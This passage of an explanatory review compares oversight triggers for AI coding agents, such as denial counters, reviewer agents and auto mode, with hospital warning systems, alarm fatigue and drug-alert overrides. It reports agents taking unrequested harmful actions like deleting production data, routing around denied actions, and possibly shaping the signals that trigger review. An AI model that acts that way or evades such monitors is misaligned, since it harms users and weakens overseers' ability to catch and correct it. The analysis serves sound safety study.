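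The counter also depends on someone being available to respond. In the early version, reaching the limit ended any run that had no user present. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. In an overnight job, the trigger can therefore fire without alerting anyone, unless the company sets up its own way to reach a person.

Codex uses a similar rule. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. The run stops after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The second limit suits long sessions better than Claude Code's total of twenty. At a steady false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent will reach twenty false blocks after about 5,000 checked actions even if nothing is wrong. Codex's limit of ten in 50 requires one in five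 recent reviews to end in a denial, however long the session has lasted.

Very few cases reach a person under this design. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use (Trębacz et al.), 720 of 10,000 actions needed permission to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer denied seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, so the reduction in interruptions comes with some misses.

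Neither company reports how often its counter fires or what people find when it does, so the counters' precision is unknown. The closest figure comes from the software company Gusto, where about 10% of Claude Code sessions contained at least one block. The share with three blocks in a row must be smaller.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

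Both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, but Anthropic doesn't say how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions contain more actions. The published percentages would then give 63 seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would look slightly worse. If the flagging rates were equal, auto mode would look much better.

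The users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different skills or tasks. The label "manual approval" may also overstate how much people reviewed, since many users had allow-rules that let commands through without a prompt. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment, which tested people and the check on the same commands.

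### Experience and task complexity

People can supervise an agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of runs among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

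Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and watch the work instead, stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, but other things could produce the same pattern. An agent that doesn't stop for approval gives its user more opportunity to interrupt. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start. More interruptions also don't mean that people catch more dangerous actions, because most of the common reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger.

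Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions as tasks got more complex. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%). This suggests that the agent can detect, to some extent, when it needs help, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

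Those figures are from before auto mode became the default and may no longer hold. Auto mode removes most approval prompts and, according to the current documentation, also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This is a concern because Yang and colleagues found that unclear requests caused most of the out-of-scope actions in their study.

Developers seem to want some process triggers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or budget wanted agents to check in when they used more than expected, compared with 20% of other developers. The survey found no such link between having intervened over repeated failed actions and wanting a check-in when they occur.

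### The argument that agents erode oversight

Mitchell and colleagues attribute poor approvals largely to how companies design agents. The user has two conflicting jobs, getting the work done and being willing to stop it. The agent produces commands, plans and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users also lose practice and so face what Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

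Mitchell and colleagues' most original concern is that careless approvals could distort training. Companies often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favor agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next users even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues don't show this happening in any particular agent, but if people approve six in seven dangerous commands, their approvals are a poor measure of safety.

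The rest of the evidence only partly supports the argument. The drop from 17% to 5% fits the fatigue explanation, but a single session can't show whether people lose skills over months. The higher interruption rate among experienced users is evidence against the argument if it reflects active monitoring.

Auto mode relieves the fatigue but may worsen the loss of practice. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A user who gets a prompt after three blocks must therefore judge an action in the middle of work they may not have followed. But the testers in the experiment were present for every prompt and still blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so auto mode may not make users much less vigilant than they already were.

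Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't be assumed to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out. Better explanations may not solve the problem either, because explanations can be wrong, and a person who reads one first may adopt its conclusion.

Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include reviewing related actions as one batch, having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, enforcing breaks, and giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which is essentially what Anthropic did to its testers. A company could do the same with its own staff, using about 100 planted prompts to measure a catch rate near 14% to within seven percentage points,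 enough to distinguish it from the 60% in Yan's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve their score. Reviewers who know that the planted errors count toward their appraisal could become good at spotting those but still miss most other errors.

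## A randomised hospital trial of alarms based on nurses' charting

None of the agent studies so far isolated a process trigger and measured whether it reduced harm. A hospital trial came close to this with CONCERN, a system that estimates which patients are getting worse, largely from how nurses chart (record their observations and care). Patients' risk of death was about a third lower where staff could see its scores. But the signal comes from skilled people watching someone else, and an agent's log contains little information of that kind.

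### Reading concern from behavior

Most hospital warning systems use vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. Nurses often notice trouble before those numbers change, for example when a patient looks paler or seems slightly confused. They then check the patient more often, and each check leaves a timestamp in the electronic record. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, propose searching such traces for patterns in how clinicians use the record system, treating those patterns as signs of what the clinicians know or suspect, and testing whether they predict what happens to patients.

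*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives two examples. A nurse may check vital signs every two hours on a ward that requires a check only every six. A nurse may also withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is usually about 90 and is now 60.

Comments on oxygen levels are another strong sign. Nurses often write them when they have to keep adjusting a patient's supplemental oxygen to maintain a normal reading. Because the reading then looks fine, the problem shows only in the nurse's extra work.

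Every hour, CONCERN processes the last 24 hours of a patient's record and gives a score of green, yellow or red. The trial used version 1.5 of the model. For version 2.0, Rossetti and colleagues list three groups of features:

- 15 charting actions, such as measuring temperature, commenting on blood pressure or withholding a dose, each counted separately at common and uncommon times of day;
- four time features, such as the hour and the day of the week;
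- 21 topics in the text of nursing notes, such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or "general concern".

The note topics are content signals, because software has to read what the nurse wrote. They add only a little to the prediction, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025). The other features are process signals, though a withheld dose is a borderline case. Software can count withheld doses without judging anything, but a nurse withholds a dose after judging the patient's condition. The whole system arguably works the same way, using process signals to detect judgments that nurses have already made.

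In past records, a red CONCERN score predicted an event 48 hours later about as well as a high score on two common vital-sign scales predicted one six hours later. The claim that CONCERN gives 42 hours more warning rests on this comparison. The result depends on where each system sets its "high" label, and it doesn't show when each would first have alerted anyone.

### The alarm load

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) explains that the designers used past records to set the thresholds. To limit alert fatigue, they aimed for 2% to 3% of patients to be red and 20% to 25% yellow. At those rates, a 30-bed ward would have six to eight yellow patients at a time and usually no more than one red. The trial report gives patients' outcomes but not the number of alarms, so the precision of a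 red score in use is unknown.

The score appears as a colored icon in the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. It doesn't interrupt anyone, unlike a drug warning that a doctor has to override. Clicking the icon shows the factors behind the score and its trend over up to 72 hours. CONCERN therefore works more like a sorted queue than a pause, and staff decide whether to act.

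### The trial and its results

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in 74 units (wards and intensive-care units) of four hospitals in two US health systems. A computer randomly chose 37 units to display the score, and the other 37 continued with usual care. Each health system took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and left out patients in hospice or palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

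| | CONCERN | Usual care | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | −35.6% |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | −7.5% |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | +24.9% |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | −11.2% |

The changes in the first three outcomes are adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and other illnesses. The reduction in the risk of death could plausibly be from 22% to 47%. The absolute difference is 0.4 percentage points, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Clinician. The 11.2% figure for length of stay seems too high, because both the averages and the adjusted ratio imply about 8.6%. Cardiac arrests also fell, but this could be due to chance.

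### More transfers and fewer deaths

A useful alarm should increase intensive-care transfers if staff had been moving some patients too late or not at all, so a rise is not necessarily a bad result. Rossetti and colleagues argue that early transfer gives doctors time to change the course of an illness.

However, extra transfers can't fully explain the difference in deaths. Per 10,000 stays, the raw counts show 40 fewer deaths and 18 more transfers, while the adjusted figures show about 34 fewer deaths and 34 more transfers. Even on the adjusted figures, nearly every extra transfer would have had to save a life. If the benefit is real, some of it must have come from moving patients sooner or treating them better on the ward.

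Two follow-up analyses fit that explanation. In *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, Lee, Cato and colleagues studied 1,013 hospital stays with an unplanned transfer to intensive care and found fewer deaths among patients who came from CONCERN wards. The project's Columbia University website, *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, summarizes a study of 54 patients who developed sepsis. Those who moved to intensive care sooner after their score rose were less likely to die, and every patient who moved more than 36 hours after the rise died. But the sample is small, and patients who moved late may have differed in other ways.

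A bigger concern is that the trial counted a death only if it was the patient's first event. In both groups, the deaths, cardiac arrests, sepsis cases, transfers and patients discharged alive add up exactly to the number of stays, so each stay appears under only one outcome. A patient who moved to intensive care and died there a week later would count as a transfer, not a death. CONCERN could therefore have lowered the death count partly by causing dying patients to be recorded under another outcome first.

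This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because nearly all the extra patients transferred would have had to be ones who were going to die anyway. Lee and colleagues also found a lower death rate after transfer, which counts against this explanation, although that rate would also fall if CONCERN wards transferred patients who were less sick. A count of all deaths in each group, including deaths after transfer, would be better evidence than either of these arguments.

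Excluding patients with do-not-resuscitate orders could cause a similar problem. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such an order earlier, a dying patient could drop out of the analysis before any event. There is no evidence that this happened, but the trial's main result depends on fewer than 500 deaths, so a small change in the number counted would affect it.

### What random assignment by unit leaves uncertain

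The computer assigned 74 units rather than 60,893 individual patients, so the groups could differ more by chance. The usual-care group had more intensive-care units than the CONCERN group (12 versus nine), and its patients had slightly more long-term illness. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for both differences, but adjustment can miss differences that the records don't capture.

Patients also moved between units. The team assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, so one group's results could reflect care given by the other. Because patients moved, the team also dropped its planned comparison of whole units over time and analyzed individual patients instead. This change was reasonable, but the team made it after publishing the original plan.

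Staff on CONCERN units knew they had the score. They also received about 30 minutes of training, along with posters and pocket cards explaining the score. The trial therefore tested the score and the training together. It compared CONCERN with usual care, not with a new alarm based on vital signs, so it can't show that process signals work better than clinical measurements. NEJM Clinician notes that warning systems based on such measurements have had mixed results, but those systems ran in other hospitals with other staff.

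### When the timing of a test predicts more than its result

A much larger set of records supports the idea that clinicians' behavior contains information that their measurements don't. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they examined whether the result or the timing and frequency of doctors' orders better predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later.

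White blood cell counts gave the clearest example. Among patients who had a *normal* result at 4 am, 85.4% survived. At 4 pm, the survival rate was 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low result and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless they think a patient is sick. Similarly, only 78.9% of patients survived when a normal result came within a day of a previous test.

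A test's timing predicted survival better than its result did for 118 (68%) of the 174 tests where either one helped. The models were deliberately simple, using little besides age, sex and race, so this doesn't mean that a doctor who knows the patient should rely on a test's timing over its result. Part of the effect reflects where patients were, since most people tested at 4 am are already in hospital. More testing can also be a good sign. Patients who had cholesterol tests were more likely to survive, probably because doctors order those at routine checkups.

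Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on such patterns might work only in the hospitals that supplied the data. CONCERN's general approach seems to work more widely. According to Columbia University, an independent team reproduced it with records from 208 US hospitals.

### Combining charting with vital signs

Agniel and colleagues found that for 60% of the 210 tests with two consecutive results, timing and results together predicted survival better than either alone. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, found the same for nurses' charting. They tried to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead, using data from 63,285 intensive-care stays. About 3% of the patients in each test of the predictions had one of these events.

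| Signal | Precision | Recall | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and alertness | 12% | 24% | 7.3 |
| Charting counts | 19% | 23% | 4.3 |
| Both | 26% | 28% | 2.8 |

Adding vital signs to the charting counts raised both precision and recall, whereas changing a threshold normally raises one and lowers the other. The comparison with vital signs alone is less fair, because that row uses a standard scoring rule with a fixed threshold, while Wan and colleagues trained the other two models on the data. The combined model still missed 72% of the events. It was simpler than CONCERN and had no information about the time of day.

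Wan and colleagues also looked for characteristic shapes in how charting rose and fell over time. That method had a precision of 3%, no better than picking patients at random, and plain counts were much more useful. The researchers suggest that at-risk patients may have no distinctive charting pattern beyond more frequent checks.

### What carries over to AI agents

An agent's extra tool calls, such as retries, are more like a patient's pulse than a nurse's extra checks, because they come from the system under observation. A nurse is a trained observer who is free to check more often and wants the patient to recover. Extra checking by an agent may even be a good sign. In the coding logs described earlier, agents that succeeded where others failed on the same task tended to do more reading and testing.

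The behavior of people who supervise agents is a closer match to nurses' charting. A developer who opens the same agent's output five times in ten minutes may be worried about it before anything has visibly failed. A company could record such checks and show them to colleagues, much as CONCERN shows a nurse's concern to doctors. Nobody seems to have tested this. The company would need a baseline, like the ward's rule of one check every six hours, so that extra checks stand out. This method also can't help with an overnight run that no one is watching, which is where a company most needs a trigger.

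The signal depends on nurses charting for the patient's sake and not to change the score. If they learned that extra entries turn an icon red, some might add entries to get a doctor's attention, and others might hold back to avoid questions. A hospital could also weaken the signal by accident, for example by automating measurements that nurses now choose to take. The trial's designers expected some drift and originally planned to update the model every three months. An interim check at the first health system found no need for updates, but one year per site may be too short to show whether charting habits change. The problem is harder with AI agents that can shape the signals used to trigger their review.

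Some of the design carries over to agents. Before the system went live, CONCERN's designers chose roughly how many patients it would flag, and they let staff see the reasons behind each score. The extra transfers also show the need for enough capacity to handle the cases a trigger flags. Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical site JournalFeed, advises hospitals to add intensive-care capacity before adopting such a system. For agents, the equivalent is reviewers with enough time and authority to stop a run.

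Companies could also copy the trial by randomly assigning runs or teams to work with or without a process trigger and then counting harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious failures from 0.95% to 0.55%, they would need about 7,300 runs per group. If failures were a tenth as common, they would need about 74,000 per group. Assigning whole teams would require more runs, but it would stop people from carrying habits between the two conditions. The company should count every serious failure in both groups, including those that happen after a person steps in.

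## Hospital records: drug warnings, monitor alarms and alert fatigue

CONCERN's designers kept red scores rare because they worried about alert fatigue. Hospitals have struggled with it for decades, mainly because of drug warnings, which appear on a doctor's screen when an order may be unsafe, and bedside monitor alarms, which sound when a vital sign crosses a limit. Staff take no action on most alerts of either kind, often for good reasons. It is much harder to tell from hospital records whether frequent alerts make staff miss the important ones.

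Drug warnings are content signals because the software judges the order itself. This evidence is therefore about the people who receive alerts, not how well process signals detect problems.

### Two explanations of alert fatigue

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two explanations for alert fatigue. In the first, overload, people get more alerts than they have time to sort, many of them uninformative, so they dismiss useful alerts along with the rest. In the second, desensitization, people respond less to a particular alert as it becomes familiar. Overload calls for fewer uninformative alerts or simpler work, while desensitization calls for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

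Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a flu vaccine was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

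The results for reminders fit the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference. Drug warnings showed a similar but weaker pattern for repeats, probably because clinicians already accepted so few that the rate could not fall much.

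Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization. Of the six newly introduced reminders they followed, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. It was a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders are a small sample, and clinicians who already received thousands of reminders a year may have been desensitized to reminders in general before the new ones were introduced.

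### What the Ancker figures can't settle

The 30% figure comes mainly from comparing clinicians with one another, so it may not predict what happens when one clinician starts getting more reminders. If it did, the number of reminders accepted per visit would be proportional to

$$n \times 0.7^n,$$

where $n$ is the number shown. This peaks at about three. The median clinician already received 3.2 per visit, so adding another would have reduced the total number accepted.

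A shortage of time would produce nearly the same data. If a clinician had time to act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit, going from 3.2 to 4.2 reminders would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, which is within the study's margin of error. The extra reminder would then waste a few seconds without making the clinician less attentive.

Unmeasured differences between patients, such as how many drugs they take, could also have affected these results. Ancker and colleagues suspect that such a difference explains why clinicians who received more *drug* warnings per visit were nearly twice as likely to accept reminders, which is the opposite of what overload predicts.

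The finding on repeats is harder to explain away. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode its repeats 88% of the time, so a larger share of repeats automatically lowers the average acceptance rate. But because they still accepted at least 12% of repeats, a five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats should lower the average by only about 3%, whereas the study found a 10% drop.

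This is useful for a company that runs agents, because repeated flags are easy to avoid. If a reviewer dismisses a flag at an agent's fortieth retry, the trigger shouldn't fire again at the fiftieth unless something else has changed.

### Familiar alerts over longer periods

Other studies had different results on desensitization. Ancker and colleagues cite a 2012 randomized study of alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. Doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

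In a much larger study, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) found that doctors heeded a smaller share of drug warnings over time. The study covered 2.7 million warnings to 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul over 18 months. The warnings appeared beside the order without interrupting the doctor, and the researchers counted an override whenever the doctor left the order unchanged. Doctors overrode 62% of the warnings overall. The override rate rose faster after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

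The rise was larger among doctors who received more warnings, which suggests that overload may have contributed. Cha and colleagues also report that warnings became more frequent after the first year. They had no record of doctors' reasons, so they can't tell whether the doctors had grown tired of the warnings or had learned which ones to ignore. The same uncertainty applies to the coding-agent testers who blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

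*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a rarer alert, which warns about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of the warnings every year from 2020 to 2024, even as the yearly number rose from 232 to 612. Many of them probably saw the warning too seldom to get used to it. Whether the information was new to them seems to have mattered far more. They accepted 40% of warnings about patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, 96% of the others.

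An influential 2006 review and a 2014 study, both cited by Ancker and colleagues, found no link between the number of alerts and the share that people override. In the 2014 study, doctors overrode about 95% of interaction warnings, which left little room for the rate to rise. Studies also define overrides differently, and this could hide a link in a review. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that cutting alerts by a given amount will raise acceptance by a predictable amount.

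### Overrides and errors

An override can be the right decision, for example when the doctor knows that the patient has taken the drug safely for years or plans to monitor the patient closely. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug warnings. Where experts checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' records, they judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

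The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate depends heavily on the type of warning. Experts usually approved more than 80% of overrides of allergy warnings. For drug-interaction warnings, the share ranged from none in one intensive-care study to 84% in another. Experts within the same study agreed closely with each other, so most of this spread must come from differences in the hospitals, the warnings or the definition of "appropriate".

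Doctors may be missing many important warnings even when most of their overrides are appropriate. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German, reports that doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction warnings and that 84% of these overrides seem appropriate. Out of 100 warnings, then, doctors rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. Even if they were right to accept the other ten, they acted on only ten of the roughly 24 warnings that mattered. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) cites research that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

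Masud and colleagues' study covers 101,492 allergy warnings at an Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than 10% of the warnings were for the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before.

The override rate barely changed when the warning was more worrying, so the overrides may not all reflect good judgment about a badly designed alert. Prescribers overrode 98.8% of warnings when the hospital had no record of the patient receiving the drug before, and 98.9% when it did. For allergies with potentially life-threatening reactions, they overrode 98.5%. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that many overrides may be automatic. In informal discussions, doctors at the hospital said they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason to get past it.

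Doctors in the Seoul hospital were more selective. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covers its emergency department over the same 18 months that Cha and colleagues studied. Doctors there overrode 57% of warnings for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Junior doctors overrode 64% of warnings and senior doctors 56%, so experience doesn't seem to be the main reason for overriding.

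A company can make the same comparison with its own reviewers. If they approve risky and routine actions equally often, they probably aren't reading what they approve, whatever their overall approval rate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) similarly advises hospitals to track response times, reasons for overrides and later harm, rather than rely on the override rate alone.

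### Alarms at the bedside

Monitor alarms are far more frequent than drug warnings. Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, cite research that counted about 950 to 990 alarms per patient per day in intensive care. Other counts are much lower. The table uses figures from *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016), with the daily rates calculated from each study's alarms and hours of monitoring:

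| Setting and year of study | Alarms per patient per day | Share needing action |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical ward, oxygen alarms only (2013) | 11 | 36% |
| Five adult intensive-care units (1999) | 39 | 26% |
| Adult ward (2011) | 199 | 20% |
| Adult intensive care (2010) | 145 | 15% |
| Adult intensive care (2013) | 103 | 6% |
| Emergency department (2006) | 114 | 0.2% |

The shares vary so widely mainly because "false alarm" has at least two meanings. An alarm can be inaccurate, for instance because a sensor slipped, or it can be accurate but require no action, as when a child's heart rate rises briefly during crying. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured both with video cameras in a children's hospital. In intensive care, 76% of alarms about a patient's condition were accurate but only 13%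 needed action. On a general ward, 39% were accurate and 1% needed action.

The false-alarm share on that ward is therefore 61% by one definition and 99% by the other. Bonafide and colleagues avoided the term "false alarm" for this reason. But ECRI (2015), a patient-safety organization, wrote that the same research found 99% of the ward's alarms were false.

The studies also use different methods. Some count every kind of alarm and others only one. In some, a nurse who was caring for patients at the time judged the alarms, while in others experts reviewed video afterwards. Only four of the 24 observational studies in the 2016 review met its standard for a lower risk of bias. Computer logs can also be ambiguous. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that two-thirds of lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. Nothing may have been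 wrong, or a nurse may have come in and turned up the baby's oxygen, and the log alone can't show which.

An international standard now defines an alarm as actionable if staff would be expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or reverse a patient's decline. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) reports that, by a similar measure, fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care are actionable. Companies that report false alarms about agents will need a similar definition. A retry alert can correctly identify a stuck agent and still waste a reviewer's time if the agent is about to recover.

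### How nurses choose which alarms to answer

Bonafide and colleagues also measured how long nurses took to respond to alarms from outside the room. They compared response times with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours:

| Earlier alarms needing no action | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
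| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but the study had only 36 nurses and 40 patients, too few to adjust for other differences. A nurse with several patients might respond slowly for lack of time, and a nurse may have good reason not to worry about a patient who sets off 80 harmless alarms.

The team's next study was larger and did adjust for such differences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that it followed 38 nurses and 100 children, whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms. Only 50 of these needed action. This time, the number of recent alarms needing no action had *no* effect on response time. Several other factors did:

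| Factor | Response time with it | Response time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a potentially fatal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse has less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Patient in the complex-care service | 5.3 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed action | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Family in the room | 11.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

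Nurses caring for a single patient also responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for those caring for more than two. Bonafide and colleagues think nurses make quick, intuitive judgments about which alarms could be life-threatening. If so, many slow responses are a sensible way to divide limited time. The adjusted result doesn't rule out fatigue, since nurses who have heard harmless alarms for years may have slowed down long before they were filmed. New nurses' faster responses are consistent with fatigue, but could also occur because new nurses have less experience telling which alarms matter.

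Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, found similar selectiveness in a Dutch newborn unit. They recorded nearly 6,000 critical alarms from ten babies in private rooms. When no nurse was already in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of the alarms. Nurses were more likely to come for a slow heart rate than for low oxygen, and for longer alarms. The median oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, so many were over before anyone could have reached the room.

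In a survey of the unit, these nurses said that most critical alarms were relevant and that they didn't receive more than they could handle. They carried devices that showed each alarm, and checked them before deciding whether to go to the patient. More than half wanted the devices to show the patient's waveforms too.

### Cutting drug warnings

Some of the best evidence for showing doctors fewer drug warnings comes from a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. According to the German review, doctors gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk combinations and properly monitored more of the remaining ones. Patients also spent less time in intensive care.

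Only five of the trial's nine units already had interaction warnings, so the new system added warnings in the other four. The improvement could therefore have come partly from showing doctors useful warnings for the first time, rather than from removing alerts. The trial's main outcome was also the number of risky combinations given, not the number of patients harmed.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) reports that a hospital removed about 13,000 noncritical warnings a month and saw no significant change in prescribing. In a survey for the same study, 76% of doctors found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted dismissing some without reading them. The unchanged prescribing suggests that the removed warnings had little effect, but it doesn't show that doctors then read the remaining ones more carefully.

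A fall in the override rate isn't good evidence of that either. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists had accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts before the change. If the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would accept 70 of the remaining 500, and the override rate would fall to 86% with no change in anyone's behavior. Hospitals should instead check whether people accept more of the remaining alerts than they did before.

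Masud and colleagues suggest that their hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy warnings because the patients had already received the drug. The lower figure seems safer because it counts only warnings for patients who received the drug after the hospital had recorded the allergy. The higher figure adds the 18% of warnings for patients who had received it only before then, and in some of those cases that dose may have revealed the allergy.

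A system can also be selective from the start. *Evaluating EHR-Integrated Digital Technologies for Medication-Related Outcomes and Health Equity* (2024) describes one that produced alerts for 0.4% of drug orders, compared with about 14% in the Seoul emergency department. These alerts were clinically valid 85% of the time and influenced changes in 43% of later orders. Other alerts need to be repaired rather than given a higher threshold. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that fired when doctors began checking a patient's medications before the pharmacist had finished.

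### Tiers of severity

Many hospitals sort alerts into tiers so that only the most serious ones stop the user. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports how often alerts at each level prevented a prescription from going ahead:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
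| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

These figures don't prove that tiers make people more attentive. The hospital put the most dangerous prescriptions in the top tier, and doctors would probably have changed many of them after any clear warning. The low figure for reminders is more informative. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts, but only about one in 100 stopped a prescription. A company with a similar tier for its agents could queue those cases and check only a sample.

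### Fitting monitor alarms to the patient

Loosening an alarm's limit is the easiest way to reduce alarms, but it also makes real problems easier to miss. The 2016 review describes a randomized trial in a recovery room that compared two limits for oxygen saturation. Lowering the limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but true oxygen shortages lasting more than a minute rose from 2% to 6%. Most of the lost alarms were unnecessary, but some had been prompting staff to help.

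Fixing the equipment avoids that tradeoff. In another randomized trial in the review, a cardiac unit that used disposable sensor wires had 29% fewer alarms about loose or failed connections than one with reusable wires. For an agent, the equivalent would be repairing an unreliable storage service instead of raising the retry limit.

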